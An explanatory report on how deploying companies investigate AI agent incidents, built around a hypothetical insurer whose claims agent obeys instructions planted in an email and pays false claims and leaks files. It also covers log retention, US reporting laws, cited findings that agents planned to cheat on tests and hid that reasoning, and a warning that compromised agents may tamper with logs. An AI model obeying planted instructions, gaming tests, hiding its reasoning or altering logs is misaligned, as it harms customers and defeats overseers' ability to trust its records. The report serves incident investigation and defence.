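# What Deploying Companies Can Find Out About an AI Agent's Actions After an Incident

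## The companies involved and the facts they need

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from someone, works out the steps, and carries them out using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write software and handle insurance claims. When an agent causes harm, the company using it has to find out what happened, but other companies usually hold much of the information it needs.

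Incidents involving AI agents are hard to investigate partly because of how agents work. A simpler AI system often takes one input and returns one output, so an investigator can look at the pair. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and exchanges with its surroundings. The particular mix of tools and data that led to the harm may never have existed during testing. The rest of the difficulty comes from the number of companies involved in one agent.

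### The chain from developer to affected outsider

The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the underlying AI model. An agent vendor builds a product around the model, connects it to tools and sells it. The deploying company uses that product in its own business. An affected outsider is a person or organisation harmed by an agent they neither bought nor used. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

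Regulators are outside the chain, and a deploying company may have to deal with one that has no contact with the developer. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, US state insurance regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI. AI developers send their incident reports to other authorities.

The terms for these companies vary. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Some legal scholars, including Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the agent vendor and "user" for the business that bought the agent. A reader who applies the EU meaning to their paper will assign knowledge and blame to the wrong company.

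Reed and colleagues' account of who knows what is useful, though it rests on legal analysis rather than a survey of companies. Developers know their models' limits and known failures but do not know how customers will use them. Agent vendors adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The deploying business understands its own use best but may not know about weaknesses that the developer or vendor found. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single company has a complete picture. They add that some risks come from how the parts interact, so no company in the chain knew of them before the agent was deployed.

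Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in real products when they documented 30 widely used agents from public information in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. One of their case studies is Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses set up their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Most of the 30 agents depend on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine let the customer choose among models from several developers, and Breeze picks one automatically. A deploying company may therefore have to ask its vendor which model was running before it knows which model developer to contact.

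One company can also fill two roles. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and sells the agent, so the customer has only one supplier to question. A deploying company can also be its own agent vendor. OpenAI (2026) describes how the US insurer Travelers built a voice assistant on OpenAI's models that takes customers through filing a car damage claim. If something goes wrong, Travelers presumably has its own software to examine, but it still depends on OpenAI to find out what happened on the model's side. A developer testing an unreleased model is its own deployer, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies such cases that way. The developer then holds nearly all the facts about an incident it has to explain.

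### An insurer and its claims agent

A hypothetical insurer buys a claims-handling agent from a software vendor. The vendor runs the agent on a developer's model, which it reaches through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The agent reads emailed claims, checks them against policy files and pays the small ones without human approval.

One night the agent reads an email in which an attacker has planted instructions. This attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish them. By morning the agent has paid 600 false claims and sent the files of 2,000 policyholders to an outsider.

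Insurers already use most of the systems in this scenario. Shift Technology (2025), a software vendor, sells insurers AI agents that can automate single tasks or entire claims, and names AXA Switzerland as an early adopter. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. In Australia, a group of Allianz AI agents handles claims for spoiled food, and experienced staff review possible rejections. That review protects customers from wrongful refusals, but it would not catch a false claim that the agents approve. Allianz would need another check for that, such as the dashboards on which managers compare the AI's outputs with actual outcomes. If each of the 600 false claims stayed below 500 Australian dollars, the size for which Allianz reports settlement in under a day, the insurer would lose less than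 300,000 dollars on them, and the leaked files could easily cost it more.

An executive at the Australian insurer Suncorp has expressed concern about outsiders attacking the company's AI claims agents, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*.

The morning after, each company in the invented case can see a different part of what happened overnight. The insurer can see the payments in its accounts and the email in its inbox. The vendor can see how its software passed text to the model and carried out the model's replies, if it kept that information. The developer sees less than many customers would expect. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner, assumes that the company hosting a model sees the requests to the model and the account behind them, but not the agent's tools or the software around it. In the insurer's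 case that account probably belongs to the vendor, so the developer may not know that the insurer exists.

In a variant of the case that matters for EU law, the same agent, from the same vendor and on the same model, sets prices for individual health insurance. The EU AI Act attaches most of its duties for AI systems to a list of "high-risk" uses. That list includes pricing health insurance for individuals but does not name paying claims. The insurer's rights to information may therefore depend on the job it gave the agent, even if the failure is identical.

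### Notice, record and cause

The insurer needs three kinds of fact: notice that something happened, a record of exactly what the agent did, and the cause, meaning why the agent did it. The record covers which emails the agent read, which payments it made, and which files it sent and when. A supplier can provide one of these kinds of fact without the others. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give up confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public advisories describe what happened but leave out the details that would explain how and why the assistant complied.

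The insurer can stop the harm as soon as it learns of a problem, because it can switch the agent off without understanding what went wrong. It loses more payments and files with every hour of delay. But another of the vendor's customers might have had grounds for suspicion first, if the same email reached it a day earlier. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that signs of an incident can be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers. They cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so an insurer takes a real risk if it relies on its supplier's alarms.

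The insurer will probably have to notify the 2,000 policyholders, and perhaps an authority, of the data leak by a legal deadline. To do this properly, it needs the part of the record that shows whose files went out and what was in them. The insurer must explain what happened by that deadline, even though other companies may be better placed to describe it.

To answer its customers, the insurer needs the full record of the agent's actions. A policyholder will want to know which medical report left the company and where it went. Another, whose genuine claim the agent paid that same night, will want to keep the money, so the insurer has to separate the 600 false claims from the genuine ones. The insurer gains little by blaming the software. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority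 argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

Recovering the loss requires the record, to prove the amount, and the cause, to show whose failing it was. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (how companies trained and built the agent), contextual factors (its task, tools and information) and what they call cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They attach no claim about human-like thought to that last term. In the insurer's case all of these could apply at once:

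- The vendor's software may have passed the email to the model without filtering it, although the vendor had advertised such a filter.
- The insurer may have given the agent access to far more files than claims handling required, with no limit on the number of payments in a night.
- The model may have treated a sentence in an email as an order, perhaps more readily since its latest update.

Each explanation would make a different company pay, so each company has a reason to prefer one of the others. The insurer also has a reason to be careful about what records it collects. Reed and colleagues note that a company that monitors closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. If the insurer's records prove that the vendor's filter failed, they may also prove that the insurer was careless with access rights.

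Whether the insurer should switch the agent back on depends mostly on what caused the incident. If the vendor has fixed a broken filter, the insurer can test the fix. If the model follows planted instructions under conditions that nobody has identified, the next malicious email may also succeed. The cause may never be firmly established. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. Asking the agent doesn't settle the question either, because, as Reed and colleagues stress, a model's account of its own reasoning has no necessary connection to the truth. If the cause remains unknown, the insurer may have to settle for a demonstration that the same attack now fails and a limit on the damage if a different one succeeds.

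The insurer wants notice within hours and a record within days, but finding the cause can take weeks. Regulators allow for this. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents calls for a likely cause at first and the definitive one in a final report.

### Reporting to a regulator and informing a customer

Reporting an incident to a regulator and explaining it to a customer are separate duties for an AI company. They have different triggers, and a company can fulfil one while owing nothing under the other. Companies that use AI products therefore may not learn of an incident even when the law requires the AI company to report it.

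Merken and Scarcella (2026), in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement in the United States that AI developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Under older laws, public companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. Newer state laws and the EU AI Act require developers or providers to report to public authorities. Only the data breach laws clearly apply to the insurer's overnight incident, and they place the duty to notify on the insurer itself.

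Reporting duties differ in their triggers as well as their recipients. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report when a listed harm results, and that a successful attack on an agent does not count by itself. If the planted email had taken control of the same agent at twelve other companies and done no listed harm there, the vendor would have no report to file under that rule, yet those companies would badly want to know. A developer might also report a grave event in its own laboratory to the state while the insurer, whose agent runs on the same model, hears nothing or reads about it in the press.

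There are reasons to keep a regulator's file confidential. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that detailed incident reports can expose trade secrets and personal data, that an attacker might cause an incident to force a disclosure, and that companies which fear exposure report less. Ezell and colleagues emphasise that outsiders cannot check findings that stay inside the developer, and that the developer has little incentive to share them. The arguments for secrecy apply much less to telling one customer what its own agent did than to publishing the file, because the customer supplied much of the sensitive material. In the invented case, that material is largely the insurer's own emails, payments and policy files. The vendor and the developer could still fairly withhold other customers' data and details of the model that an attacker could use.

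The reporting laws only partly settle what the insurer can demand, from whom and how fast. Several kinds of evidence help answer this question. Technical work on agents' records shows which facts exist and who holds them. The texts of laws show what a company owes and to whom, but not whether it complies. Court procedure determines what a judge can compel a supplier to hand over, often long after the insurer had to decide about its agent. Supplier contracts may give the insurer its most direct claim, but a large customer can negotiate terms that never become public. Only documented incidents show what suppliers actually told people, and they are a skewed sample. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases contain only what somebody reported publicly or volunteered. Rules from other industries and proposals for AI can serve as models for a duty to explain, but they give the insurer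 no right that it can use today.

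## The records an agent leaves, who holds them and how far they can be trusted

An AI agent can leave detailed records of its actions, but several companies hold parts of those records and delete them on their own schedules. The insurer in the invented case has to work out which records exist, which company holds each one and how soon it must request them. Even with every record, it may be unable to prove why the agent paid 600 false claims.

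### Which records help to explain an incident

Ezell and colleagues say the system factors behind agent incidents include the system prompt, scaffolding, training data, feedback and training methods. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that accompany requests to the model. Scaffolding is the ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out its replies.

Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information to find out whether system factors, contextual factors or cognitive errors led to an incident. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as a filter, with times and identifiers. System documentation and access include technical descriptions, records of changes, settings such as the model version, and the means to run the same system again. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how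 the agent got access to it and what errors occurred.

Different records help explain different causes of an incident. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, user prompts, outside material such as emails, and information about tools are relevant only to contextual factors. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs are relevant only to system factors. To look for cognitive errors, an investigator needs the reasoning trace, the model's responses and actions, the times and identifiers in the log, or the ability to rerun the system. The insurer can therefore use its email archive to show that an attacker planted instructions, but it would need other records to show that the vendor's filter was faulty or that the model mistook an email for an instruction.

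Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete logs by default, to keep them longer where an agent does riskier work such as helping with financial decisions, and to give them on request to "incident investigators", a term they never define. They describe deployers as companies that hold records and should share them, so under their proposal the insurer would have to hand over its own logs without clearly gaining access to anyone else's. They also expect that only certain parties, such as regulators, will see confidential data.

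The insurer could reasonably argue that it counts as an investigator, because it must find the cause before it can safely restart its agent. Its argument is weaker for the deepest access that Ezell and colleagues propose, which would let investigators of severe incidents examine the inside of the model, perhaps at the developer's premises. A developer is unlikely to give that access to every customer with a complaint. The scheme is also only a proposal, and Ezell and colleagues concede that it depends on companies volunteering.

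### Rebuilding the insurer's night

The incident begins when the attacker's email arrives in the insurer's own systems, where the insurer keeps the original. The vendor's software fetches the email and may shorten it or extract the text of an attachment. It then combines the result with the system prompt, passages from policy files and notes from earlier work, and sends everything to the developer's model in one request. Pustozerova and colleagues call this combined input the context, and they warn that a manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during the run. The insurer's copy of the email is therefore weak proof of what the model received, and if nobody stored the context, the exact input is lost.

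On the developer's servers, the model generates a reasoning trace and a response, here a request to pay a claim. The developer may also run safety classifiers, which automatically score requests and replies for signs of misuse. The response goes back to the vendor, whose software turns it into a call to the insurer's payment system. That system accepts the agent's credentials, makes the payment and records it. The cycle repeats for each claim. When the agent steals files, it reads the policy database and sends the contents out, so the insurer's database and mail server should have their own entries for those steps.

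The table below shows the usual position when the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, though a contract or a different product can change it. The last column uses Ezell and colleagues' categories, with the payment log and the classifier flag each placed in the closest one.

| Record | Who normally holds it | Can the insurer see it? | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the agent read | The insurer has the original; the vendor may have the version that went to the model | The original, yes; the model's version only through the vendor | Contextual |
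| System prompt | The vendor; the insurer has any instructions it wrote itself | In part | System |
| Tool call | The vendor; the developer has the model's request for the call until it deletes the response | Only the effects, unless the vendor shares its log | All three |
| Payment log | The insurer | Yes | Contextual |
| Reasoning trace | The developer, if it keeps the trace; the vendor may have a summary | Rarely, and then probably as a summary | All three |
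| Safety-classifier flag | The developer; the vendor may receive an alert | Only through the vendor | System |
| Model version | The vendor and the developer | Usually only if the vendor discloses it | All three |
| Change log | The vendor for its software, the developer for the model | Published notes only, unless a supplier shares more | System |

The vendor may have the only copy of some evidence. When a developer's model operates a computer for a customer, for example, the software that takes the screenshots often runs on the customer's side. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the customer's environment stores those screenshots and Anthropic does not. In the invented case, that customer is the vendor, so if the vendor deleted the screenshots, the developer has no copy.

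The insurer's own records may also have gaps. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the identity an agent used for each tool call, since an agent may act through a user's account or have its own. If the claims agent shared an account with the night staff, the insurer could not tell from the payment log which payments the agent made. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the freedom an agent has by design from the freedom it exercised. The insurer should preserve its settings from that night, such as payment limits and approval rules, before anyone changes them to stop the losses. The vendor may need those settings too.

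To separate the 600 false claims from the genuine ones, the insurer has to connect each payment to the email behind it, and that link may exist only in the vendor's log. Without a shared identifier, investigators would have to match payments to emails by time and amount. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents run across several systems whose clocks may differ, which makes the order of events uncertain. If the clocks differ by a few minutes, investigators may not be able to tell whether a warning came before or after the files left.

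### How long developers keep their copies

The insurer has limited time to ask for the developer's records. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Both figures are still in Anthropic's documents, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed related retention rules.

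Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and services whose storage the customer controls. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. An investigator five years later could therefore learn that a conversation was flagged but be unable to read it.

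Anthropic gives a narrower account in its developer documentation, saying that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for a group of its most capable models. Both statements can be true because "within 30 days" sets a maximum, so an insurer would be unwise to count on the content being available for the full month.

For that group, which Anthropic calls Covered Models, the 30 days are a minimum. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so the company has to keep the requests long enough to compare them. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to their 5.2 versions. For other Claude models, the customer's existing settings apply. Whether the developer has records from the insurer's night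 may therefore depend on the vendor's model, which the vendor probably chose on price and performance.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, also stores response data for at least 30 days by default so that the customer's application can continue its work. A vendor that uses this interface with its default settings should have another chance to recover an exchange that it failed to log.

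In the invented case, the insurer discovers the false claims the next morning, which leaves it up to four weeks to have the data preserved. The request has to go through the vendor, because the developer may not know the insurer exists. If the vendor first spends three weeks checking its own software, the developer may have only a few days left to find and preserve the data. A company that discovers false payments in a quarterly audit would be too late to save most of the data.

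The two-year period for flagged conversations may not help much either, since it applies only if a classifier flags the incident. An agent that pays small claims is doing what the insurer bought it to do, so a classifier built to detect cyberattacks or weapons research may not flag it. The mass export of policy files would stand out more.

Sometimes the developer does not have the data. Anthropic says that when companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, data from Covered Models stays with the cloud provider. The vendor would then have to ask Amazon or Google, adding a fourth company to the search.

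The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow, step-by-step compromise.

### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the developer does not store the customer's prompts or the model's responses once it has returned the answer. Customers have to request it, and OpenAI requires prior approval. A vendor that handles insurance claims has good reasons to want it, because the prompts may contain medical reports and bank details that could leak if the developer kept a copy.

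After an incident, the same arrangement leaves the developer with almost no evidence to contribute. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases, though they suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of misuse. The insurer loses a copy that the vendor could not have altered. If the insurer and the vendor later disagree over whether the filter ran, the vendor's log may be the only evidence of what went to the model, and the vendor has a stake in what that log shows.

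Some data can survive a zero data retention arrangement. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, and the arrangement does not cover certain features that need storage to work. One is Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which keeps the transcript of each session until the customer deletes it. OpenAI's documentation treats its agents interface in a similar way. A vendor that runs its agent on one of these services may therefore have a far better record than a vendor whose software sends separate requests to the model, even if both have signed up for zero data retention. However, the vendor can also delete the transcript.

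Developers have been moving towards letting customers hold the monitoring data. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. To investigate, customers have to use the information in their own systems.

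Anthropic then announced a comparable product. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of data that customers can store in their own cloud accounts, with warnings sent directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use zero data retention with generally available Covered Models. Anthropic says certain products built on Claude may offer this option to their own business customers.

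These systems could help a company that holds its own account with the developer. Travelers, which built its claims assistant on OpenAI's models, might receive alerts directly and keep the data behind them. If an insurer bought a finished agent, the vendor would probably get the alerts and hold the data instead, because the vendor holds the account and the "customer" in these announcements appears to be the account holder. Anthropic says it is working to support third-party products, but that is not yet a promise that the vendor's customers will see anything.

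The alerts may also miss an incident like the insurer's, in which a claims agent quietly obeys a malicious email. Anthropic lists offensive cyber or biological work and stolen credentials among its targets. OpenAI mentions people who repeatedly probe safeguards and agents that continue after being told to stop. None of these closely matches the insurer's case.

### Exporting logs

A company that uses a developer's own business product can often obtain logs without asking anybody. OpenAI provides compliance logs for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its assistant for large organisations. It keeps them for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. According to Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring tools for the logs, they include prompts and responses, the tool calls of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the messages and instructions of custom agents.

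But Enkrypt AI also points out that the logs leave out applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's API, because that traffic takes a different route. They omit the insurer's claims agent too, which the insurer bought from a vendor that uses the API, so it can export nothing from OpenAI. If the insurer had set up a similar agent as a custom agent inside ChatGPT Enterprise, its own administrators could have exported the agent's run messages the next morning.

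Anthropic keeps longer records for its business products. Its Compliance API offers an activity feed that goes back six years. By default, Anthropic also keeps transcripts for six years when employees run Claude Code, its coding agent, or Cowork, its agent for office work, on their own machines. A customer can set a shorter period, and local sessions under zero data retention do not appear.

Anthropic has a test version of a tool that lets vendors building on its API send technical traces of an agent's activity to a monitoring service of their choice, which keeps the traces under its own retention rules. Since the vendor chooses the destination, it could presumably have a copy sent to the insurer as well. With its own copy, the insurer would not have to meet a 30-day deadline, and the vendor could not later change that copy. The insurer would have to set this up before the incident, pay to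 store a large amount of sensitive data, and take on the duty to protect it.

### What a complete set of records cannot prove

If the insurer obtains the exact context, each tool call, the payment log and the reasoning trace, it can establish with some confidence what the agent did. The cause is harder to settle, partly because the reasoning trace, which seems to explain the agent's behaviour most directly, is among the least reliable records.

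The insurer is unlikely to see the full reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that models such as o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025, generate a chain of thought that users see only as a summary, which OpenAI says is for safety. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 also reason internally before they respond, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. A summary may leave out an important sentence, such as one in which the model mentions the attacker's instruction and decides to follow it.

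Even the full text of a reasoning trace is uncertain evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping tests. But when researchers penalised models during training for reasoning about such cheating, the models could learn to hide it. A trace is therefore most useful when it contains something incriminating. The insurer would have a strong lead if the trace discussed the attacker's instruction, but could not rule out the email's influence just because the trace never mentioned it.

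The agent's own explanation the next morning is unreliable too. OpenAI explains that in a conversation with several steps, its models' reasoning tokens, the units of text in which they reason, are discarded after each turn, while the visible inputs and outputs carry over. A model explaining last night's payments is therefore working from the visible record, much as an outside reader would. Messages the agent wrote during the night call for the same caution. If it reported that it had checked a claim against the policy file, the insurer should look for the matching entry in the database log.

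The insurer also cannot rely on the ordinary log to show what the agent was trying to do. A log may show where on a web page an agent clicked, but the investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues describe this as a semantic gap between low-level events and their meaning. In the insurer's case, a call to the payment system with a claim number and an amount looks the same whether the agent was applying the policy rules or following the attacker. Investigators have to infer which it was doing from the surrounding records, such as the email the agent had just read, and from whether it had opened the policy file.

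Rerunning the incident can test an explanation, but it may not reproduce what happened, because an agent can behave differently when it receives the same input twice. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need the same model version, runtime environment and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They also need the complete inputs, which may no longer exist. If the vendor has patched its software or the developer has updated the model, the test runs on a slightly different agent.

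Repeated trials are more informative than one. If the attack succeeds in 40 out of 100 reruns, the insurer knows that the agent is vulnerable to that email, but still has not shown what happened that night. If the attack fails in all 100 independent trials, the result is still statistically compatible with a success rate of almost 3%, so an attacker who sends 1,000 such emails could expect up to about 30 to work. Before switching the agent back on, the insurer would want many more trials, or a payment limit that makes 30 successes affordable.

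When harm comes only from the way the parts interact, no single component has failed. The vendor's log could show that its software ran correctly, and the developer's record could show that the model answered the text it received. Both would be accurate, and the insurer would have to compare them to find the problem.

Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may tamper with logs to hide what it did. They recommend storing the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. The insurer's most reliable evidence is likely to come from systems that the agent could use but not edit, such as the payment log and the mail server. If the vendor's account disagrees with those records, the insurer has good reason to examine the vendor's log first.

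## American laws that make developers report to government

A developer that investigates an incident may learn things that the insurer could never find in its own records. Some American states have passed laws that require developers to report some of this to government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three gives a customer the right to see a report, and the insurer's overnight incident is far too small to require one.

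The California and New York laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats its main definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

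Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an engrossed bill, which predates final passage, so the signed Act may differ in detail. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary of the enacted version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

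### Which companies must report

All three laws put the duty to report on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes any further training by the developer. In California and New York, the company must itself have used that much computing power or intend to use it. A vendor that adapts a developer's model to insurance with a little extra training therefore has no duty to report. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically bring a business under the developer rules either. In the invented case, only the model's developer could have a duty to report.

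Even the developer may not have to report an incident if the vendor picked a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A vendor could do this to save money, since reading short emails and checking them against policy files may not need the most powerful model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it.

New York's RAISE Act requires all frontier developers to report incidents, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as a law for companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Those companies, called "large frontier developers", have extra duties such as publishing a safety framework, and only they can be fined for failing to report.

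### Which incidents count

A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident". California and New York define the term in almost identical words, and Illinois's engrossed bill repeats them. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, or alters or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
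- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes most incidents that a business would consider serious. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

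- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The insurer's incident arguably involves the kind of conduct these laws cover. The agent paid claims and sent out files without human approval, and the laws expressly include theft by false pretence. But the insurer lost less than 300,000 dollars on the false claims, and the threshold is more than 3,000 times that amount. The agent would have to pay over two million claims of up to 500 dollars each in one incident to reach it. Even if a court counted all 2,000 leaked files as lost property, each would have to be worth about 500,000 dollars for the loss to reach the threshold.

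The other definitions don't fit either. Nobody accessed or changed the model's weights. The attacker arguably took control of the agent, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer. Even if the claims agent had hidden its payments from the insurer's night staff or disabled the vendor's filter, the developer would have nothing to report, because the agent would have defeated only other companies' controls.

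The incident would be harder to classify if the same malicious email reached thousands of companies whose agents run on one model, because the laws do not specify whether their losses would count as a single incident. Each customer would see only its own loss, so the developer might be the only company able to add up the losses.

The developer could also conclude that another company was at fault. The laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. New York's law also allows a large developer to argue that another company or factor was responsible. If the vendor's filter had failed, the developer might decide that it owed no report, and the insurer could not check that decision.

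### What the states receive

The table sets out the reporting duties. The Illinois row follows the engrossed bill.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline | Required content | Recipient | Maximum penalty, for large developers only | Public-records requests | What reaches a deploying company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved the developer's internal use | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Reports are exempt | No notice; at most an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
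| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The same four items | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Reports are exempt | No notice; an anonymised annual summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Reports are exempt | No notice; an anonymised annual summary, by 2029, and redacted audit reports on safety frameworks |

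All three laws also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that in New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. The laws do not require the developer to warn the people in danger, though the police presumably could.

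The New York and Illinois deadlines are stricter than California's partly because they can start earlier. Their 72 hours can begin when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident, but SB 53 does not define "discovering". A cautious developer might count from its first strong suspicion, while another might wait until its investigators agree.

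The reports can be very short. They provide notice and a little of the record, out of the three kinds of fact the insurer needs. The developer does not have to state the cause, submit logs, list the customers involved or describe any repairs. If it learns more later, it "may" file an amended report, so a state could receive a two-paragraph account and never learn why the incident happened.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information from after a critical safety incident. The office could adopt a publication rule without a new law. Such a rule could give customers access to the information, though it would probably cover only incidents above the existing threshold.

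California's built-in review is narrower. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies and models the law covers. The law does not instruct the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident" or to consider lower thresholds for incidents or notice to customers.

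All three states may share the reports they receive with other parts of government. California officials can send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office can share reports with other governmental bodies. The office is part of the department that supervises the state's insurance companies, so the insurer's regulator could know about a grave failure in the model behind the claims agent. The law does not direct the regulator to tell the insurer.

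The public gets an annual summary. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that New York's will be public and will include the office's observations about model safety. The underlying law requires anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials may have to be vague to keep a company anonymous. Illinois does not require its first summary until 1 January 2029, so an incident in early 2027 might not appear in one for almost two years.

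### What a customer can do under the state laws

The insurer cannot sue a developer for failing to report. New York and Illinois rule out a private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. All three laws leave rights under other laws intact, so the insurer keeps, for example, any claims it has under its contract with the vendor.

But the laws do require a developer to publish a transparency report, before or when it releases a new frontier model, that includes "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with" it. Someone at the insurer could use this to ask the developer to preserve the data from that night, even if the vendor holds the only account. The insurer would need the vendor to supply the account or request identifiers, and the developer has no duty to answer. Still, the request would be on record, and it could be worth sending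 when the developer may delete the data within 30 days.

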